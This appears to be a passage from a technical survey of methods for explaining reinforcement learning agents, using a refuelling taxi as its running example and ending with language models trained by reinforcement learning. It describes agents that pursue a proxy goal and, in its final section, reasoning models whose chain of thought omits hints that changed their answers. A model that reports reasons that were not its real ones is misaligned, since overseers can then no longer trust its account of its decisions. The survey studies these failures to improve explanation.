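People still have to choose the variables that the program connects with arrows. The StarCraft II interface provides hundreds, too many for the tests to handle, so the researchers picked six. They describe the need for known variables as a weakness of the method.

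The method also assumes that the next-step variables are independent of each other given the current state and action. This assumption would fail for a taxi on an icy road, where moves sometimes fail at random. When a move fails with the passenger on board, both the taxi and the passenger stay where they are, so their next positions are not independent.

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and many misleading correlations. They had written its rules, so they knew which variables influenced which under every action. Their method correctly identified 99.3% of these dependencies. Accuracy was 97.0% when a separate graph was learned for each action, and 90.0% when the networks were used without the tests from step 2.

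Without the tests, some of the explanations in StarCraft II were absurd. For example, the program attributed the number of supply depots mainly to the game time, because the agent always has more depots later in the game. The tests removed the arrow from game time to supply depots. But the 99.3% figure applies only to the small artificial environment, and the researchers judged the StarCraft II and Lunar Lander graphs by inspection.

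### What the agent never tried

The StarCraft II graph has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the minerals used as money. Yu and colleagues say the arrow is missing because the agent had not explored building more workers enough to reveal the connection.

The program could miss the fuel rule for the same reason. If no move in a well-trained taxi's records fails for lack of fuel, the program draws no arrow from the fuel level to the next location. Its explanation of the detour would then omit the fuel rule, even though the taxi had learned to follow it.

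The researchers overlook this possibility in one of their own examples. They recorded 150,000 steps of a finished Lunar Lander policy, with some noise added to its actions, and the program found nothing that influences whether the lander comes to rest. They acknowledge that the policy gave too few opportunities to find these influences, yet they conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration for the policy. That does not follow, because the policy could handle coming to rest so well that the influences don't show up, just as fuel could disappear from the taxi's graph. In a simulator, at least, more noise would help by occasionally stranding the taxi, so that the effect of fuel appears in the data.

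Errors in the learned equations also build up over time. If the program predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a simulation of four steps, the length of the paper's examples, is entirely correct 81% of the time. A simulation of the 15 actions that the taxi needed in the first example to refuel and deliver its passenger is entirely correct 46% of the time. Stopping after four actions would not solve this, because the taxi would only have refuelled and started back west, and the explanation would end in step costs before the delivery.

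A graph with fewer arrows is easier to read, but Yu and colleagues prove that removing arrows cannot make well-trained equations more accurate. In their experiments, they used the causal model to generate extra training experience for agents in four tasks, and these agents performed about as well as agents trained with denser, less readable models.

Training the agent on the model's simulations also ties the explanation more closely to the agent. If the model wrongly predicts that the taxi can drive on an empty tank, the taxi may learn to try it, and the error in the explanation is then part of the cause of its behaviour. But the policy is a separate neural network that selects actions without using the graph, so the graph may still not show why the agent acted as it did.

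Even a complete and correct graph would not show whether the onlooker has overlooked the fuel limit or a wall. To find out, Finkelstein and colleagues start from the policy she expected and search for changes to the MDP, sometimes several at once, that would produce it.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Reward bars and causal chains both explain an action by the reward it leads to. This assumes that the agent has learned to pursue the reward, but training can produce an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a game where the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

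During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

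On the training levels, the explanation "the agent runs right to get the coin" fits everything the agent does. The reward function also supports this explanation, because only the coin gives a reward. An observer would have no reason to doubt it until someone moved the coin.

In another of their tasks, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The natural explanation, that the agent fetches a key to open a chest, would be wrong for the surplus keys.

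The CoinRun agent used two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. If someone had divided the critic's estimate into named parts, they would have labeled this high value "coin", because the coin was the only reward in training.

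The actor did not pursue what the critic rated highest either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An explanation based on the critic would have been wrong about this agent even if it had correctly identified that the critic valued the wall instead of the coin. Agents that choose actions by their Q-values avoid this mismatch, but the names of the reward parts could still mislead.

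Counting successes may not reveal the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the trained agent had partly learned the right goal. The study suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

### When rare exceptions are not enough

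More varied training can correct the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze task, however, the agent kept relying on the goal's usual location until the goal could appear across quite a large region.

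Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the intended one. Suppose such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it may stop at this agent's policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

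The taxi's habit of visiting the station at the start of every trip could persist through training in this way. Suppose 1% of its training trips started with plenty of fuel. With the numbers from the first example, each unnecessary stop lowers the return by 17.1, so the habit lowers the average return per trip by only 0.17. An explainer who knew that training had included such trips might wrongly conclude that the taxi had learned to use its gauge.

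Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best possible return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. The taxi's habit causes a regret of 17.1 on trips with plenty of fuel and none on low-tank trips, so the program would keep choosing trips with plenty of fuel until the habit disappeared. The researchers prove that minimizing the worst regret rules out goal misgeneralization up to a small error, if the program can find the worst levels and the reward is correct there.

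They tested this in three maze tasks, two with a mouse looking for cheese and one with keys and chests. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two tasks and about 1% in the third. Regret-based training usually worked with smaller shares. The best version of it succeeded at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

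That version used the exact best return for each level, which a program could calculate for these mazes but not for most real tasks. When the method instead estimated the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task.

Neither the reward function nor some exceptions in training are enough to establish an agent's goal. Someone has to think of another goal that would explain the same behaviour, then test the agent in a situation where the two goals require different actions. For the CoinRun agent, this test consisted of moving the coin.

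## Explaining behaviour by searching altered environments

Langosco and colleagues discovered what the CoinRun agent was pursuing by moving the coin, but they had to think of that change themselves. Finkelstein and colleagues automate the search for such changes. Their program tries one change to the environment after another, retraining the agent each time, until the new agent does what the observer expected. The change that produced the expected behaviour then serves as the explanation.

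### Actor, observer and explainer

The method involves three parties. The actor is the agent, here the taxi. The observer watches the actor and expects certain actions. The explainer is a program with a possibly incomplete model of the environment and a list of changes it may make to that model.

Formally, the problem is $\langle M, \mathbb{A}, \tilde\pi, \mathcal{T} \rangle$. $M$ is the MDP. $\mathbb{A}$ is the actor's learning algorithm, which takes an MDP and returns a policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the anticipated policy. $\mathcal{T}$ is a finite set of model transforms, which are functions that turn one MDP into another, for example by removing the fuel requirement or adding a wall.

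A transform may change the states and actions, so it comes with a function $\phi$ that maps old states to new ones and a function $\psi$ that does the same for actions. The retrained agent's policy $\pi'$ satisfies the anticipated policy if

$$\psi(\tilde\pi(s)) = \pi'(\phi(s))$$

for every state $s$ in which the observer expects something. A single unexpected action is enough to fail. Among the sequences of transforms $\vec{T}$ that pass, the explainer wants the one that changes the environment least:

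$$\min_{\vec{T}} \; d\big(M, \vec{T}(M)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{A}\big(\vec{T}(M)\big) \text{ satisfies } \tilde\pi$$

Here $d$ is a distance between MDPs. In the experiments, it was the number of transforms applied, each of which changed one element of the MDP.

Finkelstein and colleagues point out that for any two policies, some mapping makes one satisfy the other. If a transform merged "east" and "west" into a single action called "drive along the road", the taxi's detour would match the onlooker's expectation, but the transform wouldn't explain the detour. So whoever writes the list of transforms decides which explanations are possible.

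### Five kinds of change

The transforms come from research on planning, where programs use them to simplify a problem and solve it faster. The experiments used five types:

| Transform | Change to the environment | What the taxi's onlooker may have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition relaxation | An action no longer needs some condition | The taxi needs fuel to move |
| Delete relaxation | An action no longer makes some true fact false | Driving empties the tank |
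| Likely outcome relaxation | Only the likeliest outcome of an action remains | A move can fail on ice |
| All-outcome determinization | The agent can choose among an action's possible outcomes | Chance decides whether a move fails |
| State space reduction | The states no longer include some variable | The fuel level matters |

State space reduction merges all states that differ only in the dropped variable. The new transition probabilities are weighted averages of the old ones:

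$$P_{\text{new}}(v \mid u, a) = \sum_{i \in u} w_i \, \Pr(\text{next state is in } v \mid i, a)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are merged states, $i$ runs over the old states in $u$, and their weights $w_i$ add up to one. Suppose the taxi's gauge has ten levels, from 0 to 9, with equal weights. A move fails only at level 0, so every unblocked move in the merged environment succeeds with probability 0.9. Refuelling no longer achieves anything, and the taxi heads for the passenger. If nearly all the weight were on level 0, most moves would fail and the taxi might never learn to deliver anyone.

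The framework allows other transforms. One adds a precondition that the observer may wrongly believe applies. Another applies to a city with several taxis and lets two of them occupy the same cell.

### Walls first, then fuel

The explainer does not know in advance which change will work. In the taxi example, it first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it. The taxi still goes to the station, so the explainer infers that the walls are not what the onlooker overlooked. It then removes the fuel requirement, and the retrained taxi heads for the passenger. With the numbers from the first taxi example, and assuming no wall stands on either route, the Q-values are:

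| Environment | Drive east first | Drive west first | Retrained taxi's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.5 | −19.1 | East |
| No walls | 38.5 | −19.1 | East |
| No fuel requirement | 48.3 | 55.6 | West |

The search resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path through a network. It starts from the original environment and applies one more transform at each step. The length of a step is the distance between the environments before and after it. The program always continues from the environment with the shortest path so far. If every transform has length one, it tries all single transforms before any pair.

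The first environment that passes is then the one with the smallest change, as long as the total distance is the sum of the steps' distances and no transform brings the environment back towards the original. A list with both "add a wall" and "remove that wall" could break the second condition, because one undoes the other.

This guarantee is based on the assumption that training always produces the same policy in the same environment, but in practice training is partly random. If the taxi learned badly in the fuel-free environment, the search would miss the right change. If two routes were equally good, a retrained taxi might take the expected one by chance, and the search would report an irrelevant change. Training several times in each environment, including the original, would help to catch such errors but multiply the computation required.

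The smallest change may also be an odd explanation. Each transform in the experiments altered a single action or variable, so lifting the fuel requirement from all four moves takes four changes. The taxi only has to drive west on this trip, so lifting the requirement from that one move is enough. The onlooker would learn that driving west requires fuel but would have to guess about the other directions. Dropping the fuel level from the state is also one change, and nothing in the program favours one of these single changes over the other.

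A change can also produce the expected action just by blocking the one the agent actually took. Suppose the list included a new precondition that makes driving east impossible. On a low tank, the taxi could then reach neither the station nor the passenger. All its actions would be equally bad, so it might drive west. If the onlooker's expectation covered only the first move, the search could accept this change even though it has nothing to do with fuel. An expectation that covers more states makes an accidental match less likely.

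### Thousands of possible training runs

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 transforms, each used at most once, and sequences of up to three, the program may have to try

$$20 + 20 \cdot 19 + 20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18 = 7{,}240$$

sequences. If the order of the transforms makes no difference, it can skip combinations it has already tried, which leaves $20 + 190 + 1{,}140 = 1{,}350$. Each of these may require training the agent again. The agents in the experiments trained for 600,000 to 1,000,000 episodes, so 1,350 runs of that length would take between 810 million and 1.35 billion episodes. If one run took an hour, a single machine would need 56 days.

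Finding a one-change explanation takes at most 20 runs. The search takes the most runs when no combination of changes works, because the program then has to try them all.

Finkelstein and colleagues propose two ways to speed up the search. The first is to start each training run from the policy the agent has already learned and begin collecting new experience in the states that the transform affects directly. After removing a wall, for example, the program updates the policy near where it stood and then works outwards.

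However, starting from the old policy could preserve the old behaviour. Without the fuel requirement, a needless trip to the station lowers the taxi's score of 55.6 points by only about 7. If the program stopped training too early, the taxi might still visit the station, and the search would wrongly rule out fuel as an explanation.

The second speed-up tests transforms in groups. If removing all the walls at once does not bring the taxi closer to the expected behaviour, the program skips the transforms that remove a single wall. This can miss an explanation. Suppose the onlooker expects the taxi to take a road north that one wall blocks. Removing that wall would send the taxi north, but removing every wall might open a shorter route in another direction. The program would then skip the transform that explains the taxi's behaviour.

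### Twelve environments and simulated observers

Ten of the 12 test environments had one agent, and the other two had several. Seven were puzzles such as Sokoban and the Towers of Hanoi, from a library in which people had written out the preconditions and effects of every action. These descriptions were available to the explainer but not to the agents. For three others, including the taxi, the explainer had to learn the transition probabilities before it could work out which preconditions to remove.

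The exhaustive search came closest to the anticipated policies but was slow. In the puzzle Triangle Tireworld, it took more than seven times as long as the version with both speed-ups. That version was the fastest and still achieved a satisfaction ratio of at least 84% in every single-agent environment. In the multi-agent environments, it lost up to 10% in satisfaction. The main single-agent results are for deep Q-learning agents, but in a supplement Finkelstein and colleagues report that the version with both speed-ups was also fastest with three other learning algorithms.

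The meaning of the 84% is unclear because the paper defines the satisfaction ratio in two ways. The main text defines it as the share of states in which the retrained agent does what the observer expected, but a figure caption defines it as the share of cases in which the search found a satisfying policy. Under the first definition, a ratio of 84% could come from transforms that do not count as explanations, because the formal problem requires a match in every state.

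The observers were also simulated. A planning program received an incomplete description of the environment, for example one without the fuel limit, and calculated the best policy for it. This makes the task easier than it would be with people. A simulated observer's predictions are wrong only because its description lacks certain facts, so changing the environment to match that description should produce the predicted behaviour. A person might also misjudge a distance or plan badly, and then there may be no altered environment in which a competent agent does what that person expects.

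Neither the satisfaction ratio nor the computing time shows whether the search found the fact the observer lacked. No people judged the explanations, and Finkelstein and colleagues leave it to others to turn a transform into a sentence in ordinary language.

### What the method still needs

The method avoids some of the limits of domain knowledge, policy analysis and environment analysis, but it has requirements of its own.

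Searching altered environments requires less domain knowledge than building a causal graph. Nobody has to suspect that fuel explains the taxi's detour, because the program generates every version of a transform automatically from the list of actions and variables. But Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that transforms must be meaningful to the observer, so the list has to include fuel under a name the observer understands. For a taxi that drives by camera, someone would first have to extract named variables from the images.

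The method doesn't look inside the policy, so it works with any network, but it requires the learning algorithm and enough computing power to run that algorithm many times. A customer who has bought a finished taxi could query its policy to make a saliency map or a surrogate tree, but she cannot retrain it.

Retraining also weakens the link between the explanation and the agent, because the explanation compares two agents trained with the same algorithm and the onlooker saw only one of them. The taxi in the earlier example always had a low tank at the start of its training trips and learned to visit the station whatever the gauge showed. The onlooker sees it make the detour with a full tank. The explainer removes the fuel requirement, trains a new taxi that never acquires the habit, and reports that the first one went to the station because moving requires fuel. That correctly describes how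 the habit arose but misdescribes what drives the taxi on this trip.

The paper's claim to use more than one element of the MDP is better supported. The search can combine changes to states, preconditions and outcomes, while a reward-only explanation cannot include a fuel limit that carries no reward of its own. However, none of the five transform types in the experiments changes the reward function. If the taxi earned a secret bonus at the station, those types would not include a transform that removes the bonus, although the framework would allow one to be added.

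Finally, the onlooker has to state what she expected. If she only asks "why did it do that?", the search has no target.

### Finding the fuel rule without retraining

Precondition relaxation comes from *Bridging the Gap* by Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), which explains why an agent rejected an alternative plan. Their method needs a simulator but no retraining. A user names concepts, and the program trains a classifier to recognize each one. The user then proposes a plan, and the program runs it until an action fails. It finds the missing precondition in four steps:

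1. It lists all the concepts that are absent from the state in which the action failed.
2. It samples other states near the agent's plan and the user's plan.
3. Whenever the same action works in one of these states, it crosses off every listed concept that is absent there too, because the action evidently does not need it.
4. It offers one of the remaining concepts as the explanation. If none remains, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

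Suppose the onlooker proposes driving straight to the passenger, and the taxi gets stuck one cell short of her. Three concepts are absent in that state: "fuel left", "passenger on board" and "at the station". When the program samples a successful move west with no passenger on board, away from the station, it rules out the last two, leaving "fuel left". If nobody had named fuel as a concept, the list would be empty and the program would report that a concept was missing, which the causal graphs of Madumal and colleagues cannot do.

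The real classifiers make mistakes, so the program works with probabilities instead of ruling concepts out. It found the correct precondition in every test, including four failed plans in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a version of Sokoban where the player must turn on a switch before pushing the box. For one plan, though, it gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.511.

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested their explanations on people. Students played the Sokoban game and received an explanation whenever they attempted an impossible action. The 23 who were told the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw saliency maps. The maps highlighted the switch but could not show that it had to be on. These results exclude 12 of the 60 responses, from participants who did not report looking at the explanation.

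For the taxi's fuel limit, this method would need far less computation than a search with retraining. But it requires a complete alternative plan, whereas an anticipated policy may cover only a few states. An onlooker who expected only a first move west would get no answer, because that move does not fail. The researchers also focus on environments without chance events. They assume that the agent decides soundly, so their explanation of the habitual taxi would again be the fuel rule.

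### Changing the onlooker's model instead

Researchers in planning often work in the opposite direction. In model reconciliation, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines it, the explainer updates the person's model of the task until the robot's plan is also the best plan in that model. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) extends the idea to policies in MDPs. In the taxi example, the explainer would add facts to the onlooker's model of the city until she would also drive east.

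The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose the onlooker knows about neither the fuel limit nor the station. Removing the fuel limit from the environment is enough to send the taxi west, so the transform search returns only that change. Adding the fuel limit to her model does not justify driving east, because her model has nothing useful there. Reconciliation would have to include the station as well. Someone who heard only that the taxi needs fuel could still wonder why it was driving towards that building.

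Model reconciliation usually requires the person's whole model of the task. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic because people would find the model cumbersome to provide, and instead uses a language model to predict where the person's model differs from the robot's. It is much easier for people to state a few moves they expect the agent to make. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) offers an initial formulation of reconciliation for reinforcement learning agents but leaves numerical experiments to future work.

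Another planning approach is closer to the transform search. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the fewest changes to a task's starting state, actions or goals that give its plans a desired property. An existential scenario needs at least one valid plan with the property, and a universal scenario needs every valid plan to have it. In their example, no delivery plan exists because a driver is at a coffee shop and cannot reach the depot where his truck is. Moving the driver to the depot in the starting state makes the task solvable.

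If the desired property is "drives west first", removing the fuel requirement creates an existential scenario for the taxi but not a universal one, because a plan that goes east first and then delivers the passenger is still valid, though slower. A trained taxi would choose the faster plan, which is why Finkelstein and colleagues run the learning algorithm instead of checking which plans are possible.

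Gigante and colleagues prove that finding such changes often has about the same computational complexity as finding a plan for the original task. The result applies to tasks with known rules and no randomness, so it does not eliminate the computation needed to retrain an agent.

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys this field and finds very few systems that combine even two kinds of change, such as altered actions and altered goals, and little work on comparing the benefits of different changes. The transform search combines several kinds but compares them only by distance, not by how much each would help the observer.

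### Pictures of the world an agent expected

Most counterfactual explanations change the state and keep the rules. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes the usual form, in which a program looks for the input most similar to the real one that leads to a different output. For the taxi, this could be "with a full tank, it would have driven west". That would be useful to a mechanic who knows the fuel rule, but someone who has never heard of the rule would have to infer it. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods to reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

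*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual MDP" in another sense. There it means a model, built from one observed sequence of events, of what would have happened on that occasion if the agent had acted differently. Such a model could show where the taxi would have ended up that morning if it had gone west, in the same traffic and with the fuel requirement still in place.

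Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the action a user wanted. They start from a model-based agent, whose world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. They add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

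The reverse model trains alongside the agent on the same recorded sequences, in reverse order. When a user asks why the agent did not take a certain action, the forward model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model works back from there to a state that would normally have come before. The user compares a picture of this earlier state with the real scene.

To test the generated pictures, the researchers altered the kitchen in a modified version of Crafter and showed 70 people a video of an agent trying to make coffee there from fictional recipes. Everyone also saw four snapshots, and 37 people saw the pictures as well. Participants then had to identify the alteration by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

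| Alteration | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The differences were significant in all four scenarios. The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group.

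The researchers deliberately overfitted the agents by training each in a kitchen that never changed. A reverse model trained on only one kitchen will tend to generate that kitchen, so participants could find the alteration by comparing two pictures. A plain photograph of the training kitchen might have helped them just as much, but no group received one. The result shows that people can use a picture of the surroundings the agent was trained for, but not how well the method would work for an agent trained in varied surroundings.

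For a taxi trained with many fuel levels, the method might not reveal the problem. After a move west on a low tank, the forward model would predict a taxi one cell further west with a low gauge. The reverse model would work back from that prediction and could return a low gauge again. Singh and colleagues add that the reverse model is limited to the kinds of states the agent met in training, and that such models may not retain facts about the environment that do not matter to the policy. An engineer also can't add a reverse model to a finished agent without the agent's training records.

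### Testing what the trained agent has learned

Retraining shows how a new agent would respond to different rules. To find out whether an existing agent has learned a rule, researchers can leave its network unchanged and edit the state. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this with a model-free agent in Crafter, where the agent can mine a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each test state, with or without a diamond and with or without the pickaxe, and recorded the agent's estimate of its future reward for each.

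An agent that only associated diamonds with reward would give a high value to any state with a diamond. In 95.61% of the tests, the value was highest when the diamond and the pickaxe were both present. The equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, succeeded in 87.67% of cases. The tests excluded diamond states in which the agent had the materials to make the missing pickaxe, because a high value would be reasonable in those states.

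A similar test could distinguish the two taxis discussed earlier. If an engineer changed only the fuel reading, the value estimates of a taxi that had learned the fuel rule should change sharply for a long trip and hardly at all for a short one. But someone has to propose the rule before it can be tested. Another limitation is that the test examines the network that estimates reward rather than the one that chooses actions, and in CoinRun the two were inconsistent.

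Naderi and colleagues also changed the environment and retrained their agent. The original agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, usually when it had little reward left to collect and was low on food, water or energy. Losing health carries a small penalty and dying in lava carries none, so the researchers concluded that the agent was avoiding the larger penalty of a slower death. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the retrained agent stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest tasks.

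This is a change to the reward function, a kind of change that the experiments with model transforms did not include. It fixed the behaviour, but it is weak evidence for the explanation, because a large enough penalty for dying would keep an agent out of lava whatever its reason for entering. Removing the small penalties for lost health would be a better test, because if the agent was walking into lava to avoid them, it would no longer have that reason.

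## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also train many current language models by reinforcement learning. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its developer then has it write answers or carry out tasks, scores the results, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring results become more likely.

### Text as the state

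In the most detailed version of the MDP, the state is the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the probability that the network gives to each possible token, usually out of a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The transition just adds the chosen token to the text. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), the discount factor is 1 and the reward comes only at the end:

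$$R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} r(s_{t+1}) & \text{if the text is finished} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $r$ may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *CPGD* (2025) also describes a coarser version, in which the whole response is a single action and the episode ends after one step. An explanation based on this version can address why the model gave one response instead of another, but not why it wrote "station" at a certain point, which the more detailed version can address.

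*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts this single-step training with training models to act over many steps. A model that uses tools changes things outside its own text and observes only part of the result, so researchers describe its task as a partially observable MDP. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the state includes databases, files and executable tools, and the model observes only what its tool calls return.

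Suppose the taxi company uses such a model to dispatch. The model reads bookings, checks fuel gauges and sends orders to the taxi. The table compares its task with the original one.

| Part of the MDP | Taxi agent | Language model as dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| State | Locations and fuel level | Instructions, messages and tool results so far, plus databases it sees only through tools |
| Action | Drive, pick up, drop off or refuel | The next token, or a tool call such as "drive to station" |
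| Transition | Moves fail on an empty tank | Tokens join the text, and tool calls change the outside world |
| Reward | −1 per action and 100 for a delivery | 1 if a program finds a completed delivery, otherwise 0 |

If the model only writes text, its transition function contains nothing like the fuel rule, because adding a token always succeeds. As with the chess program rewarded only for winning, an explanation based on Q-values could show only that a word makes a good score more likely. Once the model uses tools, its environment again contains rules like the fuel rule.

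### Familiar words still need checking

The dispatcher's instructions already contain words such as "fuel" and "passenger", so nobody has to define predicates or label images to describe its task. But someone still has to connect the network's activations, which are lists of numbers, to those words.

One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. It is trained to rebuild activations accurately, whether or not the features mean anything to people. A person or another language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

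In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that such a procedure might label "reasoning". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and other text. Inserting a few tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

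For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No feature met all the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning. These criteria are strict and apply to one feature at a time, so a model could still represent reasoning across many features. But the result shows that a plausible label can be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "plans to refuel" might just respond to the word "tank".

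Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example of a better check. Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the replacement would probably have had a different effect. However, the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, and each prompt took a lot of human work to analyse.

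A newer method produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation $h$ into a short description in English, and the other turns the description back into an activation $\hat h$. Training makes the two activations as similar as possible by minimizing

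$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose the first copy wrote "thinking about a church" whenever the dispatcher registered a low tank. The second copy could learn to turn "church" back into the low-tank activation, and the pair would score well. The developers make such codes less likely by first training both copies on summaries of the preceding text, then penalizing the first copy for straying from the style it learned. These measures keep the descriptions readable but don't ensure that they are true.

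Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by changing them. When a model was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", turned both descriptions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. In another test, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" changed the model's choices.

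Šekrst and Geld accept that the second test connects the activation to the choice, but argue that it does not show whether the activation is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else. This distinction may not matter much to someone who asks why the dispatcher sent the taxi to the station. It matters more that a description nobody has tested this way could be wrong about what the activation does.

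### Reasons that the model leaves out

Customers cannot probe a language model if the company that owns it keeps the weights private, but they may be able to read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it generates before its answer.

The dispatcher's chain of thought might be "The tank is low, so the taxi should refuel first." But suppose an earlier message mentioned that the depot manager likes taxis to stop at the station. If, without that message, the dispatcher would have sent the taxi straight to the passenger, then its chain of thought omits a cause of the decision.

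*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often 12 reasoning models with public weights acknowledged, in their chain of thought, a hint that had influenced their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested.

He used two automatic classifiers. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment, then passed the remaining cases to three language models. The table shows the results for the five hints given as text.

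| Hint | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
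| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The classifiers' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion in its chain of thought and then claim to have reached the same answer independently, which a search for phrases would count as an acknowledgment. Young did not have people label a sample of the cases, so it is unclear which classifier is more accurate. Both find many cases in which the reasoning omits the hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the share of acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had little to do with their size.

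Some of the omissions may not be real, because some answers may have switched by chance. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If a similar number switched by chance when the hint was an earlier conversation, the hint did not influence up to 186 of the 650 cases in the first row. Leaving them out would raise the first classifier's figure from 35.5% to about 50% and would affect the other rows less. However, Young notes that his hints were more explicit than those in earlier research, which may have made acknowledgment more common.

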